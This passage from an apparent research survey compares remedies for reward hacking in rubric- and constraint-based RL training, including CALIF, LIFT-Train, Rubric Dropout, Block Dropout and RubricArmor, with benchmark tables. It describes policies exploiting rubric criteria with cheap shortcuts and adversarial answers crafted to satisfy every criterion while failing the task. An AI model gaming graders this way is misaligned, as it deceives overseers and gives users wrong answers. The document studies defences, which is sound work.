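| | Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| | The starting model as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| | Larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Models trained with CALIF followed the most constraints in both cases, while those trained with the larger judge scored highest on quality. The quality comparison favors the judges, because training and evaluation used the same rating prompt. CALIF came first on all nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench for Tülu 3, and on six of them for Qwen3-4B. A likelihood test can therefore compete with a judge that needs much more compute. But this experiment has no penalty for low scores, so it doesn't directly test the formula used by Pyatkin and colleagues.

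### Writing content requirements into the task

Goldstein and colleagues state in the prompt what an answer should contain, which a general quality score doesn't specify, and score those requirements in the same reward as the other constraints. Their training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 document-writing tasks generated by the same software as LIFT-Bench. Most of the reward depends on content, so a document with the right headings but no useful text should earn little.

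They trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train for 180 steps, which allows a comparison with the IFTrain run described earlier:

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train avoided the collapse in answer length and the small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, but it lost nearly all of the gain on IFBench. The large gain on LIFT-Bench may overstate the improvement, because training used the same kind of task, scoring formula and judge as the benchmark. That judge accepts many passages that people reject, so part of the gain could come from answers that people would reject. The gains were less than one point on the two outside benchmarks with judged criteria.

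The control described earlier used a flat version of LIFT-Train, with a prompt format like IFTrain's. It also avoided the collapse, so IFTrain's prompt format is unlikely to have caused it.

Skills learned on one task format, flat or structured, partly carried over to the other. Qwen3-32B scored 0.691 on structured LIFT-Bench tasks before training and 0.798 after training only on flat tasks. Training on a mix of both raised the score to 0.919. Presenting the tasks in order of difficulty made no clear difference.

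### Rubric Dropout

A rubric can cover content and still be exploitable. Criteria such as "well organized" appear in many rubrics, so a policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy one of them earns reward for it at every step. Yang and colleagues make this less reliable by hiding a random part of each rubric during training. Their reward is

$$R_M=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{k\in M}w_k},$$

where M is the set of criteria that training keeps at this step, w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. At least three criteria always remain. All rollouts for a prompt face the same criteria, since GRPO's comparison would be unfair if one answer were graded on its facts and another on its headings.

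Dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favors on average, but it adds noise. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, and let δ_k be the difference between a rollout's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. If training drops each criterion independently, the variance of the rollout's weighted score relative to the group, before GRPO's scaling, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

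Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion of weight 4, and another beats it on four criteria of weight 1, with δ_k = 1 each time. Both have the same total lead, but with f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that relies on one criterion, as many shortcuts do. The team presents this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

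The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores on separate test questions between steps 400 and 600:

| Model | Domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
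| | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains for the 8B model are the most convincing. The smaller gains may be partly noise. When the team repeated the 4B model's medical run with 50% dropout, the average was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. Most of the other figures come from single runs.

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the 8B model's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who can afford a strong judge might get much of the benefit by stopping training early. Dropout needs no extra judge calls, and it barely changed the policy's reward on the full training rubrics. Dropping too many criteria can lower the score. In medicine, dropping 60% gave a slightly lower score than no dropout.

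If two criteria cover the same requirement, one often remains when training drops the other. Independent dropout at 50% removes both only about a quarter of the time. The team's Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so it removes both about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the three model sizes and two domains. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B model in the medical domain, where the comparison uses the weaker of the two independent-dropout runs. Using the earlier pair of runs would have put Block Dropout 1.1 points behind.

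### RubricArmor

Dropout leaves the rubric's gaps in place. RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) looks for those gaps before training begins. The same language model attacks and repairs the rubric, with a different prompt for each step. To attack it, the model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task. If a separate grading model gives the answer full marks, the first model checks, without seeing the rubric, whether the flaw is real and serious. If so, it revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a final review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted revision.

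For example, a hypothetical rubric for the vaccine prompt might require the answer to mention antibodies and say that vaccines protect against disease. The attacker could write, "A vaccine contains antibodies that kill germs for the rest of your life." This satisfies both criteria but is wrong about how vaccines work. A repaired criterion could require the answer to say that the body makes its own antibodies after vaccination.

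The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The method seems to need the attacker to write deliberately bad answers, because accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that weren't meant to be bad.

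The team then trained three small Qwen models with rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.93 to 33.64, while rubrics from a single prompt raised it to 30.24. On the instruction-following part of HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, the same model's score rose from 41.60 to 44.39 with RubricArmor but fell slightly to 41.37 with the single-prompt rubrics.

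These results show that better rubrics can produce better policies, but the evidence that they reduce hacking is indirect because the team didn't compare training reward with a reference reward step by step. RubricArmor also needs many model calls to build each rubric, although developers only have to do this once. If the model wrongly confirms a flaw, the mistake can end up in the rubric. A repaired rubric still depends on the training judge to apply it correctly.

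### Costs and remaining weaknesses

The table below shows the gain each remedy kept, compared with training without it in the same paper. These percentages and points can't be used to rank remedies across papers, because Guo and colleagues used strict IFEval accuracy, Yoon and colleagues used loose IFBench accuracy, and the papers differ in models, training data, length of training and judges. Their definitions of preserved quality also differ, and may refer to a judge's rating, a chat benchmark, a low hack rate or answers of normal length. Two teams did compare remedies within a single setup. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with KL penalties and judge bonuses, and Guo and colleagues compared IntentCheck with a weak KL penalty.

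| Remedy | Extra model during training | Gain kept | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.05 (Yoon and colleagues) | None | 0.8 of 19.2 points on IFBench | Prevents most learning |
| Early stopping | None, but finding the peak may need a strong judge for periodic tests | Depends on the stopping point | The reward doesn't show when to stop |
| Preference-model bonus (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Preference model | 4.5 of 19.1 points on IFBench | One threshold for all prompts, and a second proxy to exploit |
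| IntentCheck (Guo and colleagues) | Judge | 11.1 of 17.4 points on IFEval | Depends on the judge, and near misses earn nothing |
| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | None beyond the reference policy | 7.7 of 18.0 points on IFBench | Likelihood doesn't measure truth |
| LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | Judge | 0.8 of 16.0 points on IFBench | Small gains on outside benchmarks |
| Rubric Dropout (Yang and colleagues) | None beyond the rubric judge | Not measured on constraint benchmarks | Quality still declines, only more slowly |
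| RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) | None beyond the rubric judge, but several model calls per rubric beforehand | Not measured on constraint benchmarks | No direct measurement of hacking |
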